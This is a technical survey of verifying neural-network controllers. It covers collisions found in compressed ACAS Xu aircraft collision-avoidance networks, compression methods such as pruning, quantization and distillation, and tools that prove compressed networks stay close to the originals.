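Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop never leads to a collision. They assume, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

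Their method, state quantization, rounds the state before it enters the network. It rounds positions to a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second, and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. The method needs no bounds on neurons, so it works for a network of any size or type.

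The search starts from the collisions and goes back in time. This saves work because the collision zone, a circle with a radius of 500 feet, covers only one part in 15,000 of the area in which the system is active, which has a radius of 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres). Going backwards is also exact. While a turn rate stays fixed, the positions and velocities one second earlier are a linear function of the present ones, so a set with flat sides remains a set with flat sides. The steps are:

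1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. There are 4 squares for the position, 11 ranges for the own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the heading, 5 possible last advisories, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft are level or closing vertically. This gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For one piece, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. List the grid cells that overlap this earlier set. Run the network on each of them, once for each of the five advisories that may have come before.
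4. Keep the cells where the network really issues the advisory that step 2 assumed. If it does so in all of them, continue with the whole set. If not, split the set along the cell boundaries and keep only the matching parts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing is left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

Suppose the intruder flies east at 600 feet per second, the own aircraft flies west towards it at 400, and in the collision piece the gap is at most 500 feet. If the last advisory was "clear of conflict", the gap a second earlier was between 1,000 and 1,500 feet. If the network advises a turn there, the aircraft cannot have reached the collision this way, and the search drops this branch. If it advises "clear of conflict", the search goes back another second, to a gap of 2,000 to 2,500 feet. After 61 such steps, the aircraft would be out of range, and the search would have found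 a path from a permitted start to a collision.

If no piece yields such a path, the rounded system is safe. If one does, Bak and Tran replay it with the original network and no rounding. If the original avoids the collision, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They show that the process must end in either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision of the original one. A safety proof does not apply to the original system, but it would cover the system in the aircraft if a manufacturer installed the rounding step there.

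Such a proof has one gap because the method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, which is more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets slightly would close this gap, but their results do not include this correction.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

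The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks. In one case, a slow own aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but does not get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the own aircraft is already moving away from its path. The network then commands a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

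A third collision happens after 159 seconds of flight. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Since many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, they next restricted the own aircraft's speed. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million pieces. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a real collision. The proof therefore covers less than a fifth of the speed range the networks were trained for, starting at about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than an airliner cruises.

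Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07, or one in about 21 million encounters, when they were closing vertically. One sentence in the paper describes the intruder as slow and the own aircraft as fast in the level collisions, but the reported average speeds are 133 feet per second for the own aircraft and 998 for the intruder. The fastest own aircraft to collide in these 150 million level encounters flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a level collision with the own aircraft at 882.

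The collision rate depends heavily on whether the intruder is assumed to fly straight. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million random encounters for each of several intruder behaviours. Collisions occurred in 0.0008% of encounters with a straight-flying intruder and in 0.04 to 0.06% of those with an intruder that kept turning at a constant rate, which is at least 50 times as often. They judged that the tools of the time could not produce a full proof for the unrounded networks.

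These results show that a system can lower the overall collision rate, which Julian and colleagues measured in simulations, and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. They do not show that compression caused those collisions, because Bak and Tran did not search the original table.

### Why simpler networks passed

Other researchers have proved similar networks safe. The official ACAS X systems were still under development and partly unpublished in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems modelled on early versions. HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories and VerticalCAS gives climb and descent advisories.

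HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five layers of 25 neurons. The proof works forwards from the edge of the sensor range, on a grid of 74 million cells. A network verifier determines which advisories are possible in each cell, and the method assumes that any of them can occur anywhere in it. This took 227 hours of processor time. The set of reachable states stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft had reached the same altitude, so the proof holds for all time. The aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

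In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same method to 50 networks trained on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The method was inconclusive with a coarse grid but produced a proof with a grid that had five times as many cells.

The speeds explain most of the difference from Bak and Tran's result.

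| Networks | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | real collisions |
| ACAS Xu prototype, rounded | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | proved safe |
| ACAS Xu prototype, rounded | 200 | 185 | proved safe |
| HorizontalCAS | 200 | 185 | proved safe |
| ACAS sXu prototype | 186 | 142 | proved safe |

In both positive studies, each aircraft has one fixed speed and the own aircraft is the faster one. In the typical collision from the random simulations, the intruder was more than seven times as fast as the own aircraft. Bak and Tran also ran their search on the ACAS Xu networks using HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds, and it proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof failed when they gave both HorizontalCAS aircraft the same speed.

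The proofs also depend on how precisely the aircraft turn. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove the first HorizontalCAS networks safe if turn rates varied even slightly. They then reduced the penalty for alerting and trained new networks, which alert more often. They could prove these networks safe for turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

Irfan and colleagues also analysed the table they had trained their networks on, which gives some evidence of the effect of compression. With exact turns, they could guarantee a separation of 1,000 feet for the networks and 781 feet for the table. With deviations of up to 0.1 degrees per second, they could guarantee 819 and 410 feet, so only the networks met the required 500. With deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, neither met it. These figures are lower limits, so the true separations may be larger, but they do not suggest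 that compression made the system less safe at these speeds.

The same study shows that a network can fail open-loop checks and still be safe in closed-loop operation. Irfan and colleagues sampled regions in which the table always gives the same advisory and tested whether the networks do too. One network did so in only 67% of the volume tested.

### Climb advisories and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS had a similar history. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) first tried to derive a sufficient open-loop property from the physics. The property allows a network to give an advisory only if, one second later, a stronger or opposite advisory could still prevent a collision. Reluplex found violations in 3,957 of 42,032 queries. Some were real faults, such as "clear of conflict" just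 before a collision. Many others arose because the property requires the advice to switch from climbing to descending at exactly one point, which a trained network will always miss slightly.

The forward method does not have this problem, and Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove a smaller set of VerticalCAS networks safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof holds even if pilots accelerate up to 5 feet per second squared more or less than expected. It fails if the pilot may respond three seconds late, because the network can then keep reversing its advice while the pilot follows outdated instructions. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

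VerticalCAS is also one of the 12 problems in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues. The own aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and descends at one of four rates. To be safe, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the next ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration that the advisory allows, only the slowest descent, at 19.5 feet per second, is provably safe, and the tools found violations for the other three. If the pilot chooses the middle of the allowed range, a descent at 22.5 feet per second is also safe.

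The two fastest descents reveal little about the networks because no advice could have met the requirement. The strongest upward acceleration that any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up this hard is 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two. The descent at 22.5 feet per second is more informative because the result depends on how the pilot responds. When a violation occurs, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so it is not yet a collision.

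### What the standards use

The collisions that Bak and Tran found are faults of research networks, not of the standardised systems. The ACAS Xu networks were an early research prototype, trained on an early version of the table. Julian and Kochenderfer wrote in 2019 that the ACAS X family stores its decision logic as numeric tables, and that ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, had become an international standard. In 2020, Irfan and colleagues reported that ACAS sXu also used tables, and that the official table was available from the standards organisations ASTM and RTCA. By then, the table version of ACAS sXu had flown, while test flights with networks were only planned.

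## How are networks made smaller, and what does that do to a controller?

The networks that replaced the ACAS Xu table were small from the start of training. More often, engineers have to shrink a trained network that is too large. For an image classifier, they can measure the resulting damage as the share of images it newly gets wrong. A controller's errors also change the states it sees next, so engineers have to measure the damage in the closed loop.

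### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero. In magnitude pruning, engineers choose a threshold t, set every weight w to zero if |w| < t, and usually train the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost performance.

A small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. Suppose a neuron computes 0.2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is typically around 10 and x₂ around 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, 0.2, first, which changes the sum by about 2. Removing the larger weight would change it by only about 0.5.

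Second-order methods estimate this effect. Let E be the squared change in a layer's output, averaged over a sample of inputs, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to the weights. Changing the weights by δ then gives E = ½ δᵀHδ. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989 using the training error for E, ignores the interactions between weights. It gives each weight the score

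½ H_qq w_q²

and removes the weights with the lowest scores. In the example, H_qq is twice the average of x_q², so the scores are 0.2² × 10² = 4 and 1² × 0.5² = 0.25. The method correctly removes the second weight.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork published in 1992, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. Its score is

½ w_q² / (H⁻¹)_qq.

Suppose a neuron adds the readings of two range sensors, each with weight 1. Each reading has an average square of 1, and the average of their product is 0.9 because the sensors largely agree. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes one weight and raises the other to 1.9, which leaves an error of only 0.19.

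The matrix H has one row and one column for every weight, so nobody can invert it for a whole large network. SparseGPT, a later method for language models, works on one layer at a time. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, H has about 17 million entries, and all neurons in the layer share it.

Controllers often tolerate heavy pruning. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites several studies in which controllers trained by trial and error lost no reward after more than 95% of their weights were removed. The collision-avoidance network's errors, however, had doubled by the time 60% of its weights were removed.

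The saving in memory is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the computer must also store where each remaining weight belongs. A matrix of 256 by 256 weights takes up 65,536 bytes at 8 bits each. If 5% of the weights remain, and each needs one byte for its value and one for its column, the matrix takes up about a tenth of its original size instead of a twentieth. Scattered weights are also hard for a chip to process in parallel. Removing whole neurons avoids both problems, and halving the number of neurons in two neighbouring layers cuts the matrix between them to a quarter of its size.

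### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with a multiple of a fixed step s:

q = round(w/s), and the network then uses s·q in place of w.

The computer stores only the small whole number q. If q fits into the available bits, the error is at most s/2 per weight. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the weighted sum therefore changes by at most

(s/2) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

A weighted sum might have 256 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights between −1 and 1. Rounding the weights to 8 bits gives a step size s of 1/128 and changes the sum by at most 1. With 3 bits, s is 1/4 and the sum can change by as much as 32. If the rounding errors are random, most of them cancel, and the typical change at 3 bits is only about 1.2.

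At very low bit widths, the error can exceed s/2. With 2 bits, q can be −2, −1, 0 or 1. Kresse and Lampert set the step according to the largest weight in the matrix, so if that weight is 1, the step is 0.5 and the available values are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A weight of +1 becomes 0.5, an error of a whole step.

Engineers can round a network's weights after training or train it with the rounding already in place. Suppose two weights of 0.37 multiply the same input, and weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Rounding after training turns each weight into 0.25, so their sum falls from 0.74 to 0.5. A network trained with rounding can settle on 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 0.75. Training this way is difficult because small changes in a weight usually leave its rounded value unchanged. The slope of the rounded value is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't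 use it to tell how to adjust the weight. The usual solution is to round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the slopes.

According to Kresse and Lampert, Gil and colleagues ran earlier experiments in which they rounded and pruned controllers for a real inverted pendulum after training. The controllers largely kept their performance with 4-bit weights, but it dropped substantially with 3 bits or fewer.

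### Distillation and low-rank factors

Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher by minimising the average of

‖student(x) − teacher(x)‖²

over a sample of states x. The teacher can also be a table, as it was for ACAS Xu.

The choice of states matters as much as the formula. Recordings of a good teacher contain too few examples of returning to the lane, a problem that Bojarski and colleagues solved with off-centre images. With a teacher network, engineers can also let the student drive in simulation, collect the states it reaches, use the teacher to compute the right command for each, and train the student again.

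Low-rank factorisation replaces an m by n matrix W with a product AB, where A is m by r and B is r by n. The computer stores r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 256 by 256 matrix and r = 16, that is 8,192 instead of 65,536. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, describes W as a set of independent directions, each with an amplification factor. Keeping the r directions with the largest factors gives the best A and B. The output changes by at most the largest discarded factor times the length of the input.

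Suppose a controller issues two commands, −2x₁ and −0.3x₂. The best approximation of rank r = 1 keeps the first command and sets the second to zero. This calculation does not include the plant, which determines whether the second command is needed.

### A small weight that holds the loop together

Consider a machine whose deviation x from its target grows by a fifth in every control period unless the controller acts:

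x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.3x.

With the original controller, x⁺ = 0.9x, where x is the deviation and x⁺ is the deviation one step later, so the deviation shrinks by a tenth at every step. If pruning removes the weight −0.3, then x⁺ = 1.2x. After 20 steps, a deviation of 1 centimetre shrinks to about 1 millimetre with the original controller but grows to about 38 centimetres with the pruned one.

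A test on recorded data would barely show the difference, because the original controller keeps x close to zero and so most recorded states are small. At a deviation of 0.01 metres, the pruned controller's command is wrong by only 0.003.

Even if the test covered all states equally, the size of the output error would not show whether a compressed controller still returns the machine to its target. Suppose another compressed controller uses u = −0.6x. At every state, its command differs from the original by the same amount as the pruned controller's, but in the opposite direction. Now x⁺ = 0.6x, and the machine returns to its target faster than before.

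With the command u = −kx, this loop is stable for any k between 0.2 and 2.2. Unrelated weights can affect whether k stays in that range after rounding. If the largest weight in the same matrix is 4 and engineers use 3 bits, the step is 1, so the weight −0.3 rounds to zero and the loop becomes unstable. With 8 bits, the step is 1/32, the weight becomes −0.3125, and the loop stays stable. Giving each row of the matrix its own step can prevent the problem at 3 bits if the large weight is in another row.

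Rounding the input has a different effect. Suppose the controller reads x only to the nearest 0.1. Any deviation below 0.05 reads as zero, so the controller does nothing and the deviation grows. Once it passes 0.05, the reading jumps to 0.1 and the controller pushes it back. The machine never settles exactly on its target, but it ends up within 0.06 of it.

### A bound on what pruning can change

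In *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, Shamrai (2025) derives a limit on how much pruning one layer can change a controller's command. The analysis assumes a plant without random disturbances and a feedforward network whose activations, like ReLU, map zero to zero and never increase the difference between two inputs.

Write ‖W‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix W can lengthen a vector. Let s be the state, and let R be an upper limit on the length of the numbers entering layer k. It follows from R₀ = ‖s‖ and Rᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖ Rᵢ₋₁ + ‖bᵢ‖, applied layer by layer. If pruning changes Wₖ by δWₖ in a network with L layers, the command changes by at most

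‖δWₖ‖ · Rₖ₋₁ · ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

The error starts in layer k, where it is at most ‖δWₖ‖ times the length of that layer's input. Each later layer can multiply the error by at most the norm of its weight matrix. This argument doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen for removal, so the bound also applies to rounding or factorising a layer.

Shamrai calls the one-layer bound tight but reports no experiments, so its accuracy on real controllers is unknown. The two-neuron network used earlier to compare verifiers gives an impression:

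y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Removing x₂ from the first neuron changes y by at most 1. The bound is 1 × √2 × √2 = 2, twice the true maximum. Each further layer multiplies the bound by its norm, so five more layers with norm 3 would make it 243 times larger. Real signals seldom line up with the most strongly amplified direction in every layer, so the bound is probably far too high for deep networks.

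For several pruned layers, Shamrai adds up the separate bounds, which can give too low a total. If two weights of 1 in series are both changed to 2, the output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 4. That is a change of 3, but the formula gives a bound of 2. The formula uses the original norms throughout, although the second change acts on a network the first has already altered. Pruning usually shrinks weights, but Optimal Brain Surgeon also enlarges some of the remaining ones. Using the new norms for layers that have already changed corrects the error.

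A bound on the error in the command must still be converted into a bound on the machine's behavior. In the loop above, suppose the compressed command differs from the original by at most ε in every state. Then x⁺ = 0.9x plus an error of at most ε, and the deviation eventually falls to about 10ε or less. If ε is 0.01, the final deviation is at most about 0.1. If the weight −0.3 is missing and x lies between −1 and 1, ε is 0.3 and the limit is 3. That limit is outside the range for which ε was computed, so the argument gives no guarantee in this case. Shamrai leaves results about whole trajectories to future work.

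### Nineteen neurons that keep a lane

Engineers can also design a controller to be small from the start. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) modelled such a controller on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Convolutional layers reduce each camera image to 32 numbers, and a circuit of 19 neurons with 253 connections turns these into a steering command.

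The neurons have memory because each neuron's new value at each step is a weighted average of its old value, a resting value and one target value for each incoming connection. Stronger signals give the targets more weight, so the neuron reacts faster. An average always stays within the range of the values that go into it, so the neuron's value can't grow without limit.

The whole system is much larger than the circuit. It has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to ISTA's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), so most of them must be in the image layers. Synced's *MIT, TU Wien & IST Austria Brain-Based AI Self-Drives* (2020) reports that the system is 63 times smaller than the convolutional network it was compared with. If that ratio refers to parameters, the convolutional network had about 4.7 million. The team based that network's design on DAVE-2, which had only 250,000 parameters, so the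 new system is about a third the size of DAVE-2.

The team first compared imitation errors on about five hours of recorded driving around Boston. The average squared error was 3.22 for the circuit and 4.28 for the convolutional network, which decides from one image at a time. Two other networks with memory, an LSTM and a CT-RNN with 64 units each, had errors of 3.17 and 3.43. Removing 95% of the LSTM's connections raised its error only to 3.25. But each network's error varied by about 4 in either direction across the ten test rounds, so these averages don't reliably rank the networks.

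In the road tests, each network drove a modified Toyota Prius around a private track at 16 km/h, for five laps with clean images and two at each of three levels of artificial image noise. The team counted a crash whenever a person had to steer the car back onto the road. The LSTM had the lowest error on recorded data, but Lechner and colleagues report that it failed to drive properly once they added noise to the images. The circuit handled the noise much better. The tests were small and used the same track where the team had recorded the training data. Networks trained on public roads did not drive well there, because the track was narrower and had no lane markings.

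*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) repeats the lane-keeping task in simulation, with 125 runs per condition, and separates the effect of size from that of wiring. LTC is the neuron type described above, and CT-RNN is a simpler type. "Sparse" refers to the worm-inspired wiring.

| Control network | Crashes without noise, summer / winter | Crashes with strong noise, summer / winter |
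|---|---|---|
| 19 LTC neurons, sparse | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1% |
| 19 LTC neurons, fully connected | 0% / 0% | 18% / 2% |
| 19 CT-RNN neurons, sparse | 0% / 0% | 20% / 8% |
| 64 CT-RNN neurons, sparse | 0% / 0% | 5% / 3% |
| 64 CT-RNN neurons, fully connected | 0% / 2% | 68% / 25% |

The number of neurons does not explain these results. Among the networks with 64 neurons, the sparse one crashed far less often than the fully connected one, and in summer it crashed less often than any network with 19 neurons. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A network with no crashes in 125 runs could still have a crash rate of up to about 2.4%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to test miles.

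A follow-up, *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026), compares fully connected networks of 19 neurons on this task. It measures how much the parts of the image that influence steering shift under noise, and finds the smallest shift for a newer variant of the worm-inspired neurons. This is evidence about what the network responds to, not about how often the car leaves the road.

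### Integer networks and lookup circuits

Kresse and Lampert tested how few bits a controller needs on five standard robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. They scored each controller by its return, the total reward over a run. They trained ten networks for each setting, with rounding in place from the start of training. For each robot, they first chose the fewest bits for weights and internal values, then the narrowest hidden layers, then the fewest bits for the inputs. At each stage, the average return had to stay within one standard deviation of the full-precision result.

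In a second study, Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replaced the weights altogether. Their controllers consist of small lookup tables and work as follows:

1. Compare each input with 63 thresholds and write down a 1 for every threshold it reaches. With only three thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, an input of 0.4 would become 1, 1, 0.
2. Feed these bits into a layer of 1,024 tables. Each table reads six bits and returns one. It needs only 64 stored bits, one for each combination of inputs.
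3. Feed the results into a second layer of the same kind.
4. Divide the final bits into one group per command, count the ones in each group, and look up the command for that count.

Training adjusts the tables' contents and connections. Because the tables have no slopes, the training algorithm uses estimates based on how the output changes when input bits flip.

The table below gives median returns over ten trained controllers.

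| Robot | Hidden width | Weight bits | Input bits | Return, full precision | Return, integer network | Return, lookup circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

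(Width and bits refer to the integer networks. The full-precision networks have a width of 256.)

Two or three bits per weight were enough for every robot by Kresse and Lampert's criterion, but the criterion is lenient when results vary widely. For Hopper, full-precision networks differ so much between training runs that an integer network with a median return one third lower still met it. Inputs generally needed more bits than weights. Kresse and Lampert suggest that this is because coarse inputs make similar states indistinguishable, whereas later layers spread the information over many neurons.

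The lookup circuits did as well as full-precision networks except on HalfCheetah, where the robot learned to run, but ran more slowly. With 16,384 tables per layer and finer inputs, the return rose to about 10,300, but that version needs about three times as many tables as the test chip has.

This chip was a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. According to the design software, the integer networks would take 0.2 to 243 microseconds per command and the lookup circuits 0.02 to 0.03 microseconds. These times exclude the initial conversion of the sensor readings. Such speed could benefit the tokamak controller, which had to respond within 100 microseconds, but not a walking robot, whose motors and sensors are far slower.

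Kresse and Lampert report energy use of about 2 nanojoules per command for the circuits and between 65 and 80,000 for the integer networks. They calculate these figures by dividing the chip's power by its maximum command rate, which is 100 million per second for the circuits. The chip draws similar power with either design, about 0.2 watts for the circuits and 0.2 to 0.4 for the networks. If it kept drawing that power at 100 commands per second, it would use about 2 millijoules per command with the circuits and 2 to 4 with the networks. The actual saving therefore depends on how little power the chip draws while idle.

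Lookup circuits also make some properties easy to inspect. For the Humanoid, only 275 of the 376 inputs were connected on average, so the others cannot affect the commands. All states between the same thresholds form a cell and get the same command, so *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) can check the closed loop cell by cell and patch individual cells without changing the rest.

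All these returns come from simulation. A return measures closed-loop performance, unlike an imitation error, but as an average it can hide rare falls or collisions.

### Large driving models

The full-precision HalfCheetah network performs about 70,000 multiplications per command, one for each weight. Tesla's current driving network has about 140,000 times as many parameters. Storing each of those parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the memory they need and the data moved between memory and processor to a quarter.

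Kresse and Lampert note that rounding after training often works worse on smaller models, so large networks may tolerate it better. But they leave controllers that work from camera images to future work, so their results do not show that 2 or 3 bits would be enough for a driving model.

Pruning can remove a network's response to rare situations, because pruning methods score weights using a sample of inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for images of burning vehicles, which make up one in 10,000 images in the sample, and 0 for all others. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight of 1. Optimal Brain Damage gives that weight a score of 1² × 0.0001 = 0.0001. A weight of 0.02 on a neuron that always outputs 1 gets 0.0004. The method therefore removes the response to burning vehicles first, even though its weight is 50 times as large. Adding more images of burning vehicles to the sample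 would raise that weight's score.

Compression can cause dangerous errors even when the average difference between the compressed model's output and the original's is small. Suppose a compressed model plans exactly the same path as the original in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded scenes, but in the other ten its path is 2 metres off, into the next lane. The average difference is only 2 millimetres. A student model distilled from a large teacher, as at NVIDIA and Waymo, can have the same problem, because its training minimises this kind of average.

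A more informative test runs both models in a closed-loop simulator from the same rare scenes and counts the scenes where only the compressed model fails. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 scenes would contain about one of the ten bad ones, so developers would have to seek out such scenes.

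## Does making a network smaller make it easier to prove safe?

A compressed network computes a different function from the original, so it needs its own safety proof. Engineers can prove that the two networks' outputs stay close, reuse parts of the old proof, or verify the compressed network from scratch. Removing weights often makes verification from scratch easier, while rounding the numbers that pass through the network can make it much harder.

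### Proving that two networks stay close

Equivalence verification takes a network f, its compressed version f′ and a tolerance ε, and tries to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in a given set.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds rarely gives a useful limit on how much the two networks differ. Suppose f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs lie within ±2.1 and ±2, so subtraction allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is at most 0.1. Subtraction includes cases where f receives x = 1 and f′ receives x = −1, although both always receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, found that existing verifiers could not prove that two identical networks give the same output. One of them, ReluVal, timed out after several hours.

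Their own tool, ReluDiff, tracks the difference itself. It pairs every neuron of f with its counterpart in f′. Let h and h′ be the outputs of such a pair, and let w and w′ be the weights that connect them to a neuron in the next layer. They contribute

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

to the difference there. The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of changing this weight. For identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, and the proof takes less than a second.

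If the sums entering a pair of ReLUs differ by d, the outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. With a ReLU after each function in the example, tracking the difference still gives a limit of 0.1, while subtracting separate bounds gives 2.1. If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of the input that most affects the difference and tries again.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tightened the method's limits on each difference. It writes them as linear formulas in the inputs, much as CROWN does for single neurons. It also gives some differences their own variables, so that errors can cancel in later layers. The methods gave these results on a small network whose weights were rounded to whole numbers:

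| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, linear formulas only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Both studies used the same 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three that read handwritten digits and one that recognises a person's activity from phone sensors. The compressed versions stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. In the second study, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff. With a tolerance of 0.01 on ACAS Xu scores, which range from −0.5 to 0.5, it completed 138 of 143 verification tasks, compared with 91 for an improved ReluDiff. One property covers 42 of the networks. NeuroDiff proved it for all 42 in 14 seconds, while the improved ReluDiff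 took nearly four hours and failed on seven.

This compression was mild, however. Cutting a weight from 32 to 16 bits changes it by about 0.1% at most, whereas rounding to 2 or 3 bits can change it by half. Pairing the neurons also requires the two networks to have the same layout. A pruned network keeps the original layout if the removed weights are treated as zeros, but a distilled student with fewer layers does not.

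### From closeness to safety

A compressed network that differs only slightly from the original can violate a property that the original only just satisfies. Suppose the best ACAS Xu advisory scores better than every other by more than 0.02 on some set of inputs. If compression changes each score by at most 0.01, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most 0.02, so the advice stays the same. At the boundary between two advisories, however, the scores are tied, so even the smallest change in them could change the advice.

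*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same rule in the other direction, verifying a pruned network and transferring the result to the original. If no output differs by more than τ between the two networks, and the pruned network scores the correct class more than 2τ above every other class, the original also picks the correct class.

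Xiang and co-authors apply this idea to a closed loop in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*. They analyse the loop with a smaller network and widen its range of commands by the guaranteed limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs, so the resulting reachable set also covers the original controller. This greatly reduced the computing time in their car-following example, where the car still runs the large network and the smaller one is used only for the proof.

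### Reusing the old proof

When a verifier splits a problem into cases, it finds a reason why each case contains no violation. Many of those reasons may still hold after the network is compressed. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) built a verifier that saves these reasons and checks them first when verifying the compressed network.

The two-neuron network used earlier to compare verifiers shows how this works:

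y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. If the first neuron is off, y is at most 2, whether the second is on or off. y is also at most 2 if the second neuron is off or if both are on. These three facts cover all four on-off patterns. Each is based on a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that together rule out a violation but would not if any one were removed.

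Suppose compression changes the first neuron to ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂). y is still at most 2.1 in each of the three cases, so the verifier can run three quick checks instead of the whole search. If compression changes the neuron to ReLU(1.6x₁ + x₂), only the first fact still holds. The verifier must search the remaining cases again, and it finds a real violation at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = 2.6.

Li and Li tested two properties on quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In 94% of the proofs, at least 95% of the cores remained valid, and reusing the old proof made verification 14.1 times faster on average. They also pruned 20% of the connections in eight small digit-reading networks with 20 to 200 hidden neurons. Verification of these networks was 9.2 times faster on average, but the cores remained valid less often. In one proof out of six, at most a fifth of them remained valid, and three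 of the 32 problems took much longer with the old proof than without it. Pruning seems to disturb the relationships between neurons more than light rounding does.

Li and Li measured these speed-ups against a plain solver they wrote, so that the search strategies of other verifiers would not influence the comparison. They acknowledge that the solver's overall performance may not be satisfactory. The best tools of 2026 solve every standard ACAS Xu problem from scratch within two minutes, so reusing proofs would matter more for networks that still take hours to verify.

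### Fewer undecided neurons

Albarghouthi called for networks that are friendlier to verification and added that "less ReLUs is better", but removing a ReLU doesn't always reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check. The verifier only has to split on unstable neurons, which can be either on or off within the input set. Removing a stable neuron saves only memory and arithmetic.

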